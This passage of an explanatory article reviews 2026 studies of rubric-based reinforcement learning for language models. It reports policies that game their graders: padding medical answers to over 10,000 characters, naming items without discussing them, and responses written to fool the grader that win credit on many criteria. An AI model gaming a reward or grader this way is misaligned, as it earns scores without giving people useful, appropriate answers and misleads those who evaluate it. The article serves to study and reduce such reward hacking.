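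The extractor isn't given the target, because it might copy the target instead of reading the response. Neither the extractor nor the judge is given the image, because either might solve the problem itself and credit the response with an answer it doesn't contain.

Here too, the grader is a trained model. Several frontier models graded sample responses, and their median grade on each criterion became its label. Before training, the grader graded 71.7% of criteria correctly. Fine-tuning on the labels produced most of the improvement, raising this to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the labels raised it to 95.0%.

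The Huawei team then tested the grader on responses that deserved no credit.

| Test | With the code check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary responses | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Wrongly credited, no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Wrongly credited, plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Wrongly credited, written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |

Ordinary accuracy would not have shown the benefit of the code check, just as it did not show the flaws in the answer verifiers that policies learned to hack. But the check is reliable only if the extracted value is correct. Responses written to fool the grader succeeded on 21.4% of the criteria that used code and 13.7% of those left to the judge. The two groups contain different criteria, so this doesn't show that judges are safer, but it does show that code checks can still be fooled.

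A policy with 30 billion parameters averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks before training. Ordinary RLVR raised the average to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the training data, and the rubric method raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2. The rubric method also set the reward to zero when a response failed an essential criterion, so its gains can't be attributed to the routing alone.

### Higher scores and worse answers

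In a weighted sum, meeting several minor criteria can make up for missing an essential one. Suppose one response to the bicarbonate question gives the dose and the warning but no explanation, and another gives the warning and both explanations but no dose. Both score 0.5. Real rubrics often have 20 to 30 criteria, so a policy has many easy ways to make up for a missing decision.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the effect in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps with GRPO and no KL penalty, then scored its HealthBench answers for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score uses detailed criteria for each conversation, much like those in training. The appropriateness score uses criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The table gives averages over three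 runs for each trained policy.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
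| ProRubric plus one criterion for appropriateness | 35.3 | 43.1 |

With the weighted sum, answers grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. The policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Two judges that were given no rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a clear preference.

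The incentive was visible before any training. Naming a relevant item in the untrained model's answers without discussing it raised the reward by an average of 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Developers could run this test on a rubric before paying for a training run.

All-or-nothing groups reduce the problem because a response earns credit for a criterion only if it also meets the others in the group. In the bicarbonate example, the dose and the warning could form one group with a weight of 1.9, and the two explanations another with a weight of 1.0. The response that gives the dose then scores 1.9/2.9 = 0.66, and the one that omits it scores 0.34.

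None of the reinforcement learning methods in the table brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Ordinary fine-tuning on responses chosen as the best of six by rubric score raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but lowered scores on medical exam questions. Rubrics may be safer for choosing among a few responses than for hundreds of steps of optimisation. However, the quality of the available responses also matters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation.

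In science, it is less clear that the answers got worse. Coverage on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, rose from 51.8 to 62.9, but the answers became repetitive and padded. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, even though it rated at most 1% of them free of redundancy, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 151 pairs and the trained policy's in 15. The two judges evidently weigh completeness against length differently, and there are no human ratings to check them against. In creative and practical writing, both judges strongly preferred the trained policy's answers.

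### How much grading errors matter

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* varies the grader rather than how the scores are combined. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks using 12 graders, and scored the resulting policies with three frontier models. The table shows some results on difficult HealthBench prompts. Accuracy is the grader's average agreement with the frontier models, and the scores are out of 100.

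| Grader used in training | Accuracy | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 34 | 31 | 26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 28 | 26 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 34 | 31 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 29 | 22 | 19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 21 | 12 | 3 |

Averaged over all three subjects, Gemma 4 26B came within 1 point of the best grader in each setting, and grading with it cost about 99% less than with the frontier models. A cheaper selection came within 3 points. The researchers identified both choices after seeing the results, so a new project might not do as well. They also didn't train a policy with a frontier grader, so the best grader in the comparison may not be the best available.

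As with answer verifiers, random grading errors do little harm unless they are very frequent, because better responses still get higher rewards on average. A rubric also spreads the reward over many criteria, which reduces the noise.

Systematic errors don't average out in this way. The Qwen3 8B grader was about as accurate as Gemma 4 26B but left every policy worse than before training. The researchers didn't find the cause. Self-judging can't be the whole explanation, because only the 8B policy started as the same model as the grader, and the 4B and 1.7B policies failed too. With LFM2, the smallest policy's answers shrank to about one token.

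### Whether the two findings conflict

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* scores its policies with the same kind of rubric used in training. It therefore measures coverage, which also rose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. A policy that buried its advice under extra material could still score well. On the legal and financial tasks, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, whichever grader supplied the rewards. The added text may be useful detail or padding, and the study does not test which.

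In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate errors in grading from flaws in the rubric. They trained one medical policy with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three frontier models checked the criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Typical grading errors were accepting half of a two-part requirement or treating something implied as stated.

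This result conflicts somewhat with the optimistic view of cheap graders. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though GPT-4o-mini agreed with the frontier models on 83% of medical criteria, which looks good enough by the standards of the table above. The HealthBench runs in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* lasted only about 100 steps, so they may have ended before similar damage appeared.

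Better grading didn't make up for the rubric's flaws. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, frontier judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and the answers became more complete but less concise and less accurate.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to missing criteria, especially ones that penalise faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up the scores, but its results support both explanations. In medicine, grouping the existing criteria recovered 32% of the lost appropriateness, adding one criterion recovered 29%, and ProRubric with the extra criterion recovered 61%.

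*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by having a stronger judge grade the same responses and counting the criteria that only the training judge marks as met. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies it by giving a judge known biases. Both focus on the grader's errors, and neither is designed to find a rubric that rewards the wrong thing even when graded perfectly. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubric before training starts.
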